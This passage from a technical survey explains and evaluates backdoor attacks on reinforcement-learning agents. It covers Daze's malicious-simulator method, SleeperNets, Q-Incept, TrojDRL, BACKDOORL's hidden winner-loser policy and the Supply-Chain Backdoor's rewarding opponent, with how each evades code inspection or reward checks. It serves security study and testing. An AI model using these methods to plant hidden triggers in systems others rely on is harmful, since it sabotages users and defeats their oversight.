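| Share of triggered games not won | Chen and colleagues | 96.9% |
| Relative fall in return, compared with the clean team | Fang and colleagues | 48.6% |
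| Probability of the target action | Ma and colleagues | not calculable from win rates or returns |

Three of these figures are close because the clean team almost always wins. For a weak team, they differ. A team that wins 20% of its games with or without the trigger has a fail rate of 80% but a relative fall of zero. This is why Chen and colleagues also require a high win rate in ordinary episodes before they call an attack successful.

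The probability of the target action doesn't measure harm, so it can't be ranked against the other metrics. Liu and colleagues trained several victims in the video game Pong with different amounts of poisoning. One victim took the target action after 33.4% of triggers, and its return fell by 37% when the opponent made trigger moves in 30% of its time steps. Another took the target action after 55.4% of triggers, but its return fell by only 14%.

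Even two trigger success rates may not be comparable. A target of four actions in a row is harder to hit than a single action. If the victim gets each action right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it completes the sequence only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of the time. Results also depend on how often the trigger is used. The Pong victim that lost 37% when trigger moves took up 30% of the steps lost only 14% when they took up 5%.

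Finally, the attacks differ in how much training data the attacker altered. Fang and colleagues poisoned 5% of episodes on the 8m map. Chen and colleagues allowed trigger actions in about half of all episodes after an initial clean period. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* inserted the trigger in 1% of time steps in its simulated robot tasks. When Fang and colleagues raised their rate from 2% to 20%, the attack reduced the win rate more, but clean performance also fell more. A larger measured effect may therefore reflect heavier poisoning rather than a better attack.

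### Separating the trigger from the backdoor

The trigger moves may hurt performance even without a backdoor, so the tester also has to show them to a clean policy. Liu and colleagues include this control in their results for a four-player volleyball version of Pong. The attacker plays on the victim's side, and the trigger is the attacker standing still for four steps. The table gives the victim's average return at a 3% poisoning rate, meaning that the attacker had a 3% chance of starting a trigger at each ordinary step of training.

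| Victim | No trigger | Trigger moves in 30% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.1 | 10.4 |
| Backdoored | 10.0 | 3.3 |

Comparing the bottom right figure with the top left gives a fall of 8.8 points, or 73%. But the backdoored victim was already 2.1 points weaker before anyone triggered it. A clean victim also lost 1.7 points, presumably because a teammate who keeps standing still isn't much help. That leaves about 5 points for the backdoor:

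$$(R_{bd} - R_{bd}^{\delta}) - (R_{cl} - R_{cl}^{\delta}) = (10.0 - 3.3) - (12.1 - 10.4) = 5.0$$

In ordinary two-player Pong, by contrast, a tester who skipped the control would slightly underestimate the backdoor. The attacker there is an opponent, and a clean victim's return rose from 18.9 to 19.4 when the opponent wasted moves on the trigger. The BLAST row has no figure for a clean team facing the trigger. One enemy unit stepping back and forth for five time steps seems unlikely to explain a fall from 95.6% to 3.1%, but the test would be easy to run.

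The opposite control is to test the backdoored policy with moves that are not the trigger. At a minimum, this measures how often the policy takes the target action without the trigger. In the game Surround, a normally trained agent chose one of its five actions 28% of the time. If that action were the target, a trigger success rate of 28% could mean the trigger had no effect. Liu and colleagues used a sequence of four actions as the target. Their victim performed it only 0.7% of the time without a trigger, so chance can't explain much of the attack's 83.2% success rate.

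The timing of triggers can inflate the success rate in a similar way. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues let a second network choose when to show the trigger during training. The success rate generally exceeded 80% in training but dropped to between 12% and 26% in testing. The network had learned to pick moments when the victim was likely to take the target action anyway, because it lost no reward by doing so. A tester should therefore show triggers at random times, or at times fixed before observing the victim's behaviour.

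Behavior that almost matches the trigger is also worth testing. For the StarCraft trigger, this could be the same westward and eastward steps at a slightly greater distance. If the team still collapses, the backdoor may respond to more than its designer intended, which would make it easier to find by accident. Or there may be no backdoor, and the policy may just handle odd movement badly, like the victims in Gleave's experiments.

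### Seeds, maps and opponents

Training starts from random numbers, so the same attack can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Researchers therefore repeat the training with different starting numbers, called seeds. In the robot waiter task from *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, the adapted SleeperNets had an average trigger success rate of 74.5% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 49.4 points. Because the rate must fall between 0 and 100%, a spread that wide means the attack worked almost perfectly in some runs and hardly at all in others. The average describes none of these runs well, and it may also understate the danger from a contractor, who could train five policies and deliver the one whose backdoor works best.

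Detecting a small loss of clean performance takes many games as well as several seeds. The BLAST teams differed by 1.9 percentage points without the trigger. The standard error of that difference would be about 1 point if each team had played 1,000 games, and about 3 points if each had played 100. A company that plays 100 acceptance games therefore couldn't tell such a loss from chance.

Averages across tasks can also hide large differences between them. *TooBadRL* includes results for an earlier single-agent attack with in-distribution triggers on nine control tasks. With PPO, a common training algorithm, the attack's average trigger success rate works out at 42%, but the rate was 96% on the pole-balancing task CartPole and 0.03% for a two-legged walking robot. Clean performance can vary by task too. Across the four games that Wang and colleagues tested, the backdoored victims won 4.6% less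 often than normal agents on average, in relative terms. Nearly all of that drop came from the sumo game, where the win rate without the trigger was 28.1%, compared with a baseline of 35.5%. In the other three games, the victims' win rates would have looked normal.

Testers need several opponents for two reasons. A victim trained against a single opponent may lose to anyone who plays differently, and a tester could mistake that weakness for a backdoor. To check for this, Liu and colleagues trained victims against diverse opponents. These victims played well against other harmless agents but remained vulnerable to the trigger. A backdoor may also affect results against only one opponent. A policy that wins 95% of its games against each of nine opponents and 5% against a tenth still averages 86%, which might pass as an ordinary result, so the tester should report the lowest win rate separately.

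In a mixed team, the tester also has to vary which unit the attacker controls, because testing only a less influential unit could make the team look safer than it is. Chen and colleagues tried all three unit types in a StarCraft team of seven marines, two marauders and a medivac. Their attack beat an adapted version of BACKDOORL when the adversary was a marauder or the medivac, but only matched it when the adversary was a marine, which has less influence on what its teammates observe.

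### What the trigger costs the attacker

Trigger moves take up time that the attacker could have spent playing well. To measure the effect, the tester has the attacker perform the trigger against a clean opponent and compares its score with its score in normal play. Liu and colleagues did this in Surround and concluded that the trigger slightly reduces the attacker's performance, but the returns they report do not fall as triggering increases. The return was 9.63 without trigger moves and 9.72 when trigger moves filled 30% of the steps.

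Using the trigger may hurt the attacker in other settings. In one of Wang and colleagues' games, two simulated humans run towards opposite finish lines, and the attacker stands still at the start as the trigger. The victim's win rate fell from 47.1% to 9.9%, but the attacker's also fell, from 52.2% to 20.8%, because 69.3% of the games now ended in a tie. The baseline was two normal agents playing without the trigger, so the results don't show how much the attacker lost just by standing still. An attacker who wants to stop the victim from winning would still use this trigger, but one who wants to win the race would do better without it.

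## Backdoors planted by a malicious simulator

In the first backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning, the attacker showed the victim a trigger during training and gave a high reward for the target action whenever the trigger appeared. A simulator author usually can't do this, because the user's own code computes the rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* presented Daze in February 2026, an attack that changes only what the agent sees and how the simulated world responds to its actions. The paper calls Daze the first backdoor attack that needs no access to rewards. The Supply-Chain Backdoor also leaves the victim's rewards unchanged, but it works through an opponent.

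### Attacks that pay for the target action

In 2019, *TrojDRL* showed that tampering with as little as 0.025% of the training data could plant a backdoor. In the tampered data, the target action earns a fixed bonus of +1 and other actions a fixed penalty of −1. A stronger version of the attack also sometimes overrides the agent's choice so that it tries the target action more often.

Fixed rewards fail when the target action reduces the agent's future rewards by more than the bonus and penalty make up for. Rathbun and colleagues proved in the Q-Incept paper that overriding the agent's choice doesn't help, because an agent forced to take the target action still experiences the consequences.

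A larger bonus could outweigh that disadvantage, but it could also worsen the agent's ordinary behaviour. Rathbun and colleagues proved this in 2024 with a small example in which an agent chooses between a fast path and a slow one. The slow path has more steps, so the agent meets more triggers there and collects more bonuses. It learns to prefer the slow path even though the fast one is better without the tampering.

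The SleeperNets attack cancels the rewards that follow a triggered step, so the attacker must see those rewards first. The attacker also adjusts the reward just before the trigger so that the trigger doesn't change the value of earlier states. SleeperNets reached 100% trigger success on six tasks, with three seeds each, and kept at least 96.5% of the clean return. On one of these tasks, merging onto a highway, TrojDRL without overridden actions reached only 57.2% trigger success.

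In Q-Incept, the attacker trains a separate Q-network on the agent's experience, including the rewards, to identify steps that went well, then relabels the actions in those steps as the target action. In steps where the agent's action was much worse than average, the attack inserts the trigger but leaves the non-target action in place, so the agent associates ignoring the trigger with poor results. Q-Incept achieved a trigger success rate of 93.2% in CAGE-2, a simulated network-defence task. Without the relabelling, the rate stayed below 5%.

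### How Daze works

Daze replaces the payment with a loss of control. It adds four steps to the simulator's normal operation:

1. On a small share of time steps, chosen at random, the simulator adds the trigger to the agent's observation.
2. The agent chooses an action, and the simulator compares it with the target action.
3. If the two match, the simulator doesn't carry out the action. It shows the agent the same moment again without the trigger, and the agent chooses afresh.
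4. If they don't match, the simulator ignores the agent's choices for a while and carries out random actions instead. It also marks the observations during this period, so that the agent can recognise this "dazed" condition. Then normal play resumes.

The third step matters because the target action is often harmful. If the robot crashed in the simulator whenever it took the target action in response to the trigger, it would learn to avoid that action. The third step keeps the agent from learning during training what the target action does when the trigger is present.

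When the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, a wrong choice leads to 8 random steps in the paper's usual setting. If actions are continuous, the number of steps grows with the distance from the target, so an error of 0.5 leads to 4 and an error of 1 leads to 8. The agent can therefore tell when it is getting closer, which helps because it is unlikely to hit an exact steering angle by chance.

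The attacker can punish the robot without seeing or changing any rewards, because random actions usually take it to worse states and the user's reward code correctly gives those states lower scores. The attacker also doesn't need to know the task, because random actions work poorly for almost any task.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each good step and 0.2 points for each random one. If it ignores the trigger and the simulator takes over for 8 steps, it loses

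$$8 \times (1 - 0.2) = 6.4$$

points before discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is about 4.6 points. It could be larger if the random actions leave the agent in a bad position, for example by tipping over a walking robot.

The agent may also lose a little reward by obeying, because seeing the same moment twice uses up a time step and the user's code might give no reward for that step. In this example, it would then lose 1 point by obeying, still much less than the 6.4 it would lose by disobeying. But if random steps earned 0.9 points each, the agent would lose only 0.8 points by disobeying and would do better to ignore the trigger. Daze therefore works best on tasks where a few random actions greatly reduce the agent's reward.

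An attacker can put the malicious code in a wrapper, a thin layer of software between an uncompromised simulator and the learner, so the simulator's developer may have nothing to do with the attack. Vyas and colleagues include environment wrappers among the open-source components that an attacker could corrupt.

Developers often add random actions and strange image patches to a simulator deliberately, a technique called domain randomisation, so that a policy can cope with noisy sensors and imperfect motors. Their presence therefore doesn't prove that a simulator is malicious. Daze differs in that its random actions occur only after the agent sees the trigger and doesn't respond in one particular way. Someone with a full log could look for that connection, and for steps where the world didn't move. In one experiment, the trigger appeared on about 0.3% of 15 million training steps, so a full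 log would show it roughly 45,000 times.

### What the theorems guarantee

The paper proves that Daze works if acting at random is never optimal. It calls a policy $\pi$ reasonable if, in every state $s$, following the policy is worth more than taking one random action and then following it:

$$V_\pi(s) > \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \mathcal{U}(A)}\left[Q_\pi(s, a')\right]$$

Here $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$, and $\mathcal{U}(A)$ means every action is equally likely. The assumption is that for any policy that is not reasonable, some reasonable policy has a higher expected return from every state.

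Let $M$ be the original task and $M'$ the task as the tampered simulator presents it. The first theorem states that any policy optimal in $M'$ takes the target action in every triggered state. The second states that any such policy is also optimal in $M$ whenever no trigger is present.

The first theorem holds because a policy that ignores the trigger has to spend time acting at random, which by assumption can always be improved on. The second follows because an optimal policy always obeys the trigger, so the simulator never takes control away from it. The policy is then effectively playing the original game, and must play it well to be optimal. A learner that gets better at the tampered task therefore gets better at both of the attacker's goals, without a trade-off between them.

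The theorems apply to optimal policies, which real training only approximates. They also describe a slightly idealised attack in which obeying the trigger takes no time, so the environment moves on as if the agent had chosen its normal action. The implemented attack can't determine what the policy would normally have done, so it repeats the current state instead.

The assumption can fail in some states without ruining the attack. For example, a random choice does no harm at a fork where both paths are equally long. The paper argues that Daze should still work if the agent is likely to reach later states where random actions do hurt. The assumption was not guaranteed to hold in any of the tasks in the paper's experiments.

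### Results in simulation

The first experiments used three robot-control tasks in MuJoCo, with agents trained by PPO. The simulator showed the trigger on 1% of time steps. The target action set every motor command to −1, which makes the robot fall over or stop moving. Each figure in the table is an average over five seeds and 100 episodes.

| Task | Trigger success rate | Return without trigger, backdoored | Return without trigger, clean |
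|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |

Clean performance fell by 6% in Half Cheetah, about as much as it varied between runs, and did not fall in the other two tasks. Versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets adapted to continuous actions did much worse, with best success rates of 65.5% and 7.5%, even though both could change rewards.

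In these tests, the simulator added two numbers to the observation, one as the trigger and one to mark the dazed steps. The results show that the training method works, but because no real sensor would produce either number, they don't show that an attacker could trigger the backdoor on a real robot.

The 1% rate also excludes the time steps with random actions, which made up another 2% of training in Half Cheetah. Daze therefore interfered with about 3% of all steps there, while the other attacks interfered with 1%. This difference probably doesn't explain the other attacks' poor results, since the paper reports that raising their rates didn't improve them, but a defender should count both kinds of tampering.

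The length of the punishment mattered more than how often the trigger appeared. In a separate set of Hopper runs with a trigger rate of 1%, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with a scaling factor of 1, where even the largest errors led to only a couple of random steps. Success rose to 70% with a factor of 4 and 92% with the usual factor of 8. Doubling the trigger rate to 2% with a factor of 4 reduced success from 70% to 55%.

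Daze did even better against TD3, a training algorithm that learns from its own estimate of how good the next state is. Success rates were at least 99.5% on all three MuJoCo tasks. According to the paper, this is because TD3 learns that dazed observations lead to poor results and then avoids any action that causes them. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the user will choose.

In four Atari games, the trigger was a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen, shown on 0.3% of time steps. Daze reached success rates from 97.6% in Breakout to 99.9% in Frogger, with no clear loss of clean performance in any of the games. When they could change rewards freely, the older attacks did about as well. But the Q-Incept paper tested them on three of the same games, with the same target actions and the same poisoning rate, while holding rewards to their normal range:

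| Game | Daze | SleeperNets, rewards unrestricted | SleeperNets, rewards in range | TrojDRL, rewards unrestricted | TrojDRL, rewards in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 99.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 88.2% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 99.9% | 100% | 0.0% | 95.7% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 99.4% | 100% | 11.3% | 98.6% | 13.5% |

Clipping rewards therefore does a lot to stop TrojDRL and SleeperNets but nothing to stop Daze, because every reward Daze produces is genuine.

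Daze was least successful on Breakout, where its success rate fell to 74.1% with DQN, an older algorithm. Rathbun and colleagues found Breakout by far the easiest game for attacks that change rewards, probably because a single action seldom matters much. The same property may weaken Daze, since a few random moves while the ball is far away do the player little harm.

### From the simulator to real robots

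The Intersection task uses two small wheeled Turtlebot2 robots. The learner approaches a crossing from the south and sees it through a depth camera. The second robot comes from the east, stops for a random length of time, and then either goes straight or turns right. The learner earns points for progress and 200 for reaching the other side. It loses 5 points for each step it spends in the crossing before the other robot has passed, and 100 for a collision.

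The trigger was a plus-shaped object in front of the learner, and the target action was driving forward at full speed. In simulation, the position and size of the plus varied slightly so that the policy wouldn't depend on one exact image. The researchers cut a plus out of foam and hung it from the ceiling of a real test area built to match the simulator. With the foam in view, the learner drove into the other robot instead of waiting, and a Fetch robot trained for the waiter task turned sharply left.

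The hardware runs show that a backdoor planted in simulation can survive the move to physical robots, but not how reliably. The success rates of 92.3% for Intersection and 93.2% for the waiter come from simulation. The hardware evidence is videos and a comparison of the robots' speeds in individual runs with and without the trigger.

The paper describes these as the first backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning to cause harmful behaviour in real robots, as far as its authors know. At about the same time, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, tested attacks on a physical TurtleBot3, using a printed patch on the floor as the trigger. Their own attack worked in 83.5% of trials, compared with 34.5% for TrojDRL and 21.3% for SleeperNets. They didn't test Daze.

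Their robot combined a camera with a laser scanner. The patch changed the camera's image, but the scanner's readings varied from run to run, and Huang and colleagues blame this mismatch for the older attacks' failures. The Intersection robot used only a depth camera, so Daze hasn't been tested under such a mismatch. The 83.5% is also a poor estimate of what a simulator author could achieve, because that attack adds its own term to the training objective, which requires control of the training program.

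### When the simulator is itself a learned model

Some robotics teams now train robots in a world model, a neural network that has learned from recorded video to predict what will happen after each action. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, June 2026) applies the principle behind Daze to such models. The attacker supplies the recordings and alters the video frames too slightly for a person to notice. When the trigger object is in view, the world model predicts sensible futures if the robot takes the target action and useless ones if it does anything else.

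The attacker tampers with the images and leaves the model and the reward unchanged, so a user could inspect every line of the simulator's code and find nothing wrong. Rathbun and colleagues used this method to plant a backdoor in a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They assume that the attacker has a full copy of the world model and can calculate how each pixel affects its predictions. This is plausible for a published model but much less so for a private one.

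### Several agents learning together

Intersection has two robots, but only one learns. The other follows a fixed script, so the theorems apply as they would to any single-agent task. They also apply in the earlier example, where a company buys finished driving policies for the cars around its own, as long as those policies don't change.

If the others are also learning, the cost of acting at random changes as they learn. In the earlier coordination game, where matching picks earn both players 10 points, suppose the partner picks A with probability $p$. The victim's best choice earns $10\max(p, 1-p)$ per round, while a random choice earns 5 whatever the partner does. Eight random rounds therefore cost the victim

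$$8 \times \left(10\max(p, 1-p) - 5\right)$$

points. A partner that always picks A makes this 40 points, which is a strong reason to obey the trigger. Early in training, when the partner might pick either letter with equal probability, the cost is zero. The incentive grows only as the two agents settle on a convention.

In some competitive games, the assumption that random play is never optimal may fail once training reaches its intended result. In rock-paper-scissors, two good players both choose at random, and neither can do better by changing strategy. If the simulator takes over and plays eight random moves, the victim loses nothing on average.

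Members of a team share one reward, so the victim's teammates also lose points while the victim is dazed. They might learn to rely on that agent less, which would change how the team plays even without a trigger. The second theorem rules out this side effect for a single learner but not for a team.

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) provides the closest theory to this setting. The attacker sits between several learners and the environment, and tries to make all the agents follow a policy it has chosen. It can replace their actions, as Daze does, or change their rewards. An attack counts as efficient and successful if the amount of tampering and the number of departures from the chosen policy both become negligible relative to the length of training.

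Liu and Lai proved that in some games, an attacker who can only replace agents' actions cannot make them learn a policy the attacker has chosen, even with complete knowledge of the game. The proof covers only attackers who act on the current situation, without memory. One difficulty is that the agents may settle on a different equilibrium, so the attacker has to make the chosen policy the only one. Liu and Lai also identified conditions under which replacing actions is enough, and showed that an attacker who can change both actions and rewards succeeds without knowing the game in advance.

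The impossibility result doesn't directly apply to Daze, which has an easier goal and more tools. Daze only needs to cause one response to a rare trigger, and it can alter observations and repeat a moment as well as replace actions. But the result shows that an attacker who can't change rewards may face obstacles with several learners that don't exist with one.

No published experiment appears to have tested Daze, or any similar attack through the simulator alone, on agents that learn together. Yu and colleagues' 2026 paper lists multi-agent attacks including BACKDOORL, MARNet, BLAST and One4All (which manipulates one member of a cooperative team), but none that works only by changing the simulator. A company that trains its agents together could test this by adding Daze to a copy of its simulator and training one victim twice, first with the other agents' policies frozen and then with all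 the agents learning. If the trigger success rate is high in the first run and low in the second, joint learning is interfering with the attack. If it is high in both, the company should treat its simulator as a route for backdoor attacks, regardless of what the theorems leave unproven.

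## Backdoors triggered by an opponent's moves in competitive games

An opponent can trigger a backdoor through its own movements because the victim must observe them to play. A malicious simulator, unlike an opponent, can also insert a trigger directly into the victim's observations. BACKDOORL demonstrated a backdoor triggered by movements in 2021, although its attacker had to build the victim's policy. In the Supply-Chain Backdoor, which Liu and colleagues first published in May 2025, the attacker only supplies an opponent for the victim to train against, and that opponent always follows the game's rules.

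### How BACKDOORL merges a winner and a loser

Wang and colleagues assume that a developer builds the policy for a user who can inspect the program for suspicious code but can't interpret neural network weights.

The developer needs a policy that plays well, $\pi_{win}$, and a policy that loses as fast as possible, $\pi_{fail}$. The obvious way to combine them is a rule:

$$\pi_{hardcoded}(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{fail}(s) & \text{if triggered} \\ \pi_{win}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

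This rule behaves exactly as the developer wants, but a user who inspects the code could find the branch and the variable that records whether the trigger has appeared. The developer therefore uses the rule only to produce examples, then trains a single network to imitate them.

First comes the losing policy. With the other agent's policy held fixed, the developer trains an agent on the reversed reward plus a constant penalty $c < 0$ for every time step:

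$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(c - R_1(s^{(t)}, a_1^{(t)}, s^{(t+1)})\right)$$

The penalty trains the agent to finish quickly. With $c = -0.01$ and no discounting, an agent that loses after 110 steps accumulates 1.1 points in penalties, while one that loses after 50 steps accumulates 0.5.

Standing still would also lose most games, but often slowly, and the victim has to remember the trigger until it has lost. In a race between two four-legged robots, a stationary robot blocks its opponent, which spends many steps getting around it. The trained loser took 223 steps on average to lose that race, compared with 266 for a robot that did nothing. In the same race between two-legged robots, it took 54 steps instead of 110.

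Next, the developer records games between the hard-coded victim and an adversary. At each ordinary step, the adversary has a fixed probability of starting the trigger sequence, which it completes before returning to normal play. The hard-coded victim has access to a flag that marks the trigger, but the developer leaves the flag out of the recordings, which contain only the victim's observations and actions.

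Finally, the developer trains an LSTM on these recordings by behavioural cloning, a form of supervised learning that reduces the distance $\ell$ between the network's action and the recorded one:

$$\sum_i \sum_t \ell\left(\pi(s_i^{(t)}), a_i^{(t)}\right)$$

Some recordings show a robot playing well to the end, while in others it plays well until the opponent behaves in a certain way, then collapses. Because the flag is missing, the network can reproduce both only if it detects the difference in the opponent's movements. It must also retain that information, since the opponent soon returns to normal play. After about 150 passes through the data, the networks reliably copied both kinds of behaviour.

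If customers can only send observations to a policy and receive actions, the developer can skip the imitation learning and hard-code the backdoor as an "if" statement, which would be as well hidden as a trained network's weights. *PolicyGuard* tests a hard-coded version of BACKDOORL for this reason.

### Four games

Wang and colleagues used simulated robots in three kinds of game. In Run to Goal, two robots face each other and each tries to reach the finish line behind the other. One version used four-legged "ants" and another used humanoids. In You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid tries to reach a line while the other blocks it. In Sumo, a humanoid wins if it has touched its opponent and is still standing after the opponent falls.

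In all four games, the trigger was the opponent standing still at the start of the game, or about 60 steps in for Sumo. The table shows how often the victim won over 1,000 games in each condition. It also includes results from 2026, when Yu and colleagues ran BACKDOORL on three of the games to evaluate a defence.

| Game | Wang and colleagues: no trigger | Wang and colleagues: trigger | Yu and colleagues: no trigger | Yu and colleagues: trigger |
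|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 49.9% | 23.8% | 49.9% | 18.8% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 47.1% | 9.9% | – | – |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 48.7% | 18.3% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 33.0% | 15.9% |

The later drops of 17 to 31 percentage points are close to the original 17 to 37, so the attack doesn't depend on one lucky training run.

However, a victim that stops winning may tie instead of losing. Wang and colleagues write that the trigger raised the victim's losing rate by 4% to 33%, but that range leaves out the humanoid race, where most triggered games ended in a tie and the victim lost less often than before. In Sumo, the losing rate rose only from 29.7% to 34.4%, because a humanoid that falls over before anyone has touched it gets a tie. This is presumably why the trigger worked best after the two humanoids had had time to meet.

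### How long the opponent has to stand still

The attacker wants a short trigger, because spectators might notice a robot that refuses to move. Wang and colleagues varied the length, with these results for the victim's win rate:

| Game | No trigger | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 49.9% | 40.9% | 31.7% | 16.5% | 5.0% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 47.1% | 11.2% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
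| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 27.8% | 19.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 8.7% |

A five-step trigger caused most of the damage in the humanoid race but had little effect against the ants. The paper describes the trigger as indiscernible to the human eye, which is believable for five steps but hard to believe for 100, since most of the victim's games lasted only 60 to 70 steps. The authors also concede that long triggers are less stealthy.

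Other movements also triggered the backdoor, so a tester who checks only for opponents that freeze would miss them. When the opponent shifted to the left instead, the victim won 22.9% of the ant races and 2.9% of the humanoid ones. In You Shall Not Pass, an opponent with a bent left arm reduced the victim's win rate to zero.

The experiments don't include a clean policy facing the same trigger, so some of the fall in win rate might come from the ordinary fragility that Gleave's adversaries exploited. The poisoning results suggest that the backdoor accounts for much of the fall, at least for the ants. The triggered victim won 44.2% of its races at a poisoning rate of 10%, 40.7% at 20%, 32.6% at 30% and 26.0% at 40%. There is no obvious reason why fragility towards a motionless opponent would increase with the poisoning rate.

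Those rates are much higher than the fractions of a percent that TrojDRL needs, and Wang and colleagues don't specify whether the rates are percentages of steps or of episodes. The high rates hardly matter for this attacker, because the customer receives a finished network and never sees the recordings. A rate of 40% is therefore no easier to discover than one of 10%, except through its effect on ordinary play.

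*PolicyGuard* describes an attempt to evade its own detector by training a BACKDOORL victim whose harmful actions differed only slightly from its normal ones. At poisoning rates up to 40%, the network didn't learn the backdoor. Above 40% it did, but its ordinary win rate dropped considerably. A network trained by imitation needs a clear difference between its normal and harmful behaviour to learn the backdoor, and a defender can look for that difference.

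### An opponent that pays for obedience

A company can avoid BACKDOORL by training its own policy, but it will still need opponents to train against. Good opponents take time to produce, so many developers download them. The Supply-Chain Backdoor of Liu and colleagues exploits this practice. The attacker publishes an opponent that plays well but contains additional logic.

The supplied opponent is always in one of four states:

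| State | What the opponent does | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | Plays to win, as a normal opponent would | Occasionally, at random, triggering |
| Triggering | Performs the trigger moves | Observing |
| Observing | Checks whether the victim responds with the target action | Rewarding if it does, winning if it doesn't |
| Rewarding | Loses on purpose | Winning |

The observing state is the difficult one because players can't directly see which button the other has pressed. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the opponent a detector that infers the victim's action from the opponent's own view of the game, with 99.5% accuracy.

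A detector mistake would reward the wrong response. In 1,000 triggers, an untrained victim choosing at random among six actions would take the target action about 167 times, and the detector would misread about 5 responses. That is too few to keep the victim from learning the backdoor. A detector could make many more mistakes in a game where players can't see each other, or where two actions have the same visible effect.

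For the rewarding state, the opponent switches to a policy that gives points away. All of its moves are legal, though some are bad, and the victim scores its points under the game's normal rules. The company's reward code works correctly, and a check for rewards outside the normal range would find nothing.

### Why the victim learns to obey

An invented example shows the victim's side of the bargain. Suppose the target action is a small mistake that costs the victim 0.2 points on average. If it makes this mistake after the trigger, there is a 0.9 chance that the opponent will concede a point 20 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the victim's net gain is

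$$0.9 \times 0.99^{20} - 0.2 \approx 0.74 - 0.2 = 0.54$$

The victim's training algorithm raises the probability of actions that lead to higher returns, so the victim learns to make the mistake whenever it sees the trigger.

With these numbers, obeying stays profitable even if the point takes up to about 150 steps to arrive. With a discount factor of 0.95, this limit falls to 29 steps, and the gain at 20 steps falls to 0.12.

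What the victim would have scored anyway matters more. Let $p_1$ be its chance of winning the point if it obeys and $p_0$ its chance if it doesn't. If the point arrives after $n$ steps and the target action costs $k$, the net gain becomes

$$\gamma^n (p_1 - p_0) - k$$

The first calculation assumed $p_0 = 0$, but the victim gains less from obeying if it would win some of these points anyway. If it would win half of them without help, its gain drops from 0.54 to about 0.13. If it would win 70% of them, obeying loses it about 0.04 points, and the victim shouldn't learn the backdoor.

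When the attacker uses the trigger after deployment, the opponent no longer rewards the victim for taking the target action. The victim still makes the mistake, and the opponent keeps playing to win. The mistake may also do more damage than it did during training, when the opponent could choose not to exploit it.

After one trigger, a BACKDOORL victim plays to lose the whole game, while a victim of the Supply-Chain Backdoor makes one error, or a short run of them, and then plays normally until the next trigger. The attacker in the Supply-Chain Backdoor may therefore have to repeat the trigger many times, which fits the earlier finding that the loss in Pong depended strongly on how much of the game the trigger moves filled.

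### Results in Pong, Boxing and Surround

Liu and colleagues tested the attack in three two-player Atari games. In Pong, each player moves a paddle and tries to get a ball past the other player. In Boxing, two fighters score by landing punches. In Surround, each player leaves a wall behind them as they move and loses the round by running into something.

| Game | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|
| Boxing, PPO with an LSTM | 91.3% |
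| Surround, with a target of four actions in a row | 83.2% |
| Pong, across training algorithms and networks | 31% to 48% |

The best-known figure for this attack comes from Boxing. In the abstract of the conference version, Liu and colleagues report a peak success rate above 90% and an 80% fall in the victim's return, with 3% of the data corrupted. In Pong, the same attack failed more often than it succeeded. An engineer assessing a system's exposure can expect a success rate anywhere from a third to nine tenths, depending on the game and the network.

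Memory helps the attack in at least two ways. First, a recurrent network can keep track of a trigger spread over several moves. Agents without recurrent memory usually get the last few frames of an Atari game together, so they can detect a short trigger, but they lose it once those frames have passed. Second, memory can help the victim learn to connect the target action with the attacker's reward. PPO relies on a critic that predicts future rewards, and shortly after the trigger, the screen may look much the same whether or not the victim has taken the target action. A critic with memory can distinguish the two cases and learn to predict the reward when the victim has taken the action, which gives the action credit immediately.

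This puts the defender in an awkward position, because memory is often what makes an agent competent.

How closely the players interact also matters. In Boxing, the opponent is close to the victim, its movements are easy to see, and it can concede points immediately by letting the victim hit it. In Surround, it can concede by steering into a wall. In Pong, the players affect each other only through the ball, so the opponent can't concede until the ball comes back. By then, the victim may have taken many other actions that could equally well explain the point.

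The attack may also have had weak results in Pong because the victim was already winning easily. A clean victim had an average return of 18.9 in games that end at 21 points, so it was winning roughly nine points out of ten by the end of its training. Free points add little to the return of such a player. In Surround, the attacker's return against a clean opponent was 9.63 out of a possible 10, so its opponent would rarely score without help. Results from three games are not enough to distinguish this explanation from the others, but supplying opponents of different strengths in the same game could test it. If it is correct, a company is most at risk when its own agent is weak and the downloaded opponent is strong, which is usually why a company downloads one.

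### Does ordinary play give the attack away?

The attack is stealthy in some respects, as Liu and colleagues claim. The opponent breaks no rules, and standing still for four steps looks like hesitation. *Plan2Cleanse*, which groups this attack with BACKDOORL, points out that such activations are rare, spread over several steps and dependent on how two agents interact. A filter that examines one observation at a time would therefore miss them.

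The attack is less successful at preserving the victim's clean performance. In Pong, with PPO and a convolutional network (a standard type for images), the victim's return without any trigger fell from 18.9 to 15.3 when the opponent used a 3% trigger rate. This 19% loss is ten times the loss in the BLAST example.

If the victim won every game, a return of 18.9 would mean that it conceded about two points per game, and 15.3 would mean nearly six. A company that counts only victories would see a perfect record in both cases. Comparing returns would reveal the difference if the company knows what a clean victim should score. It may not know, because the obvious way to find out is to train a second victim against other opponents, and the company downloaded this opponent to avoid needing others.

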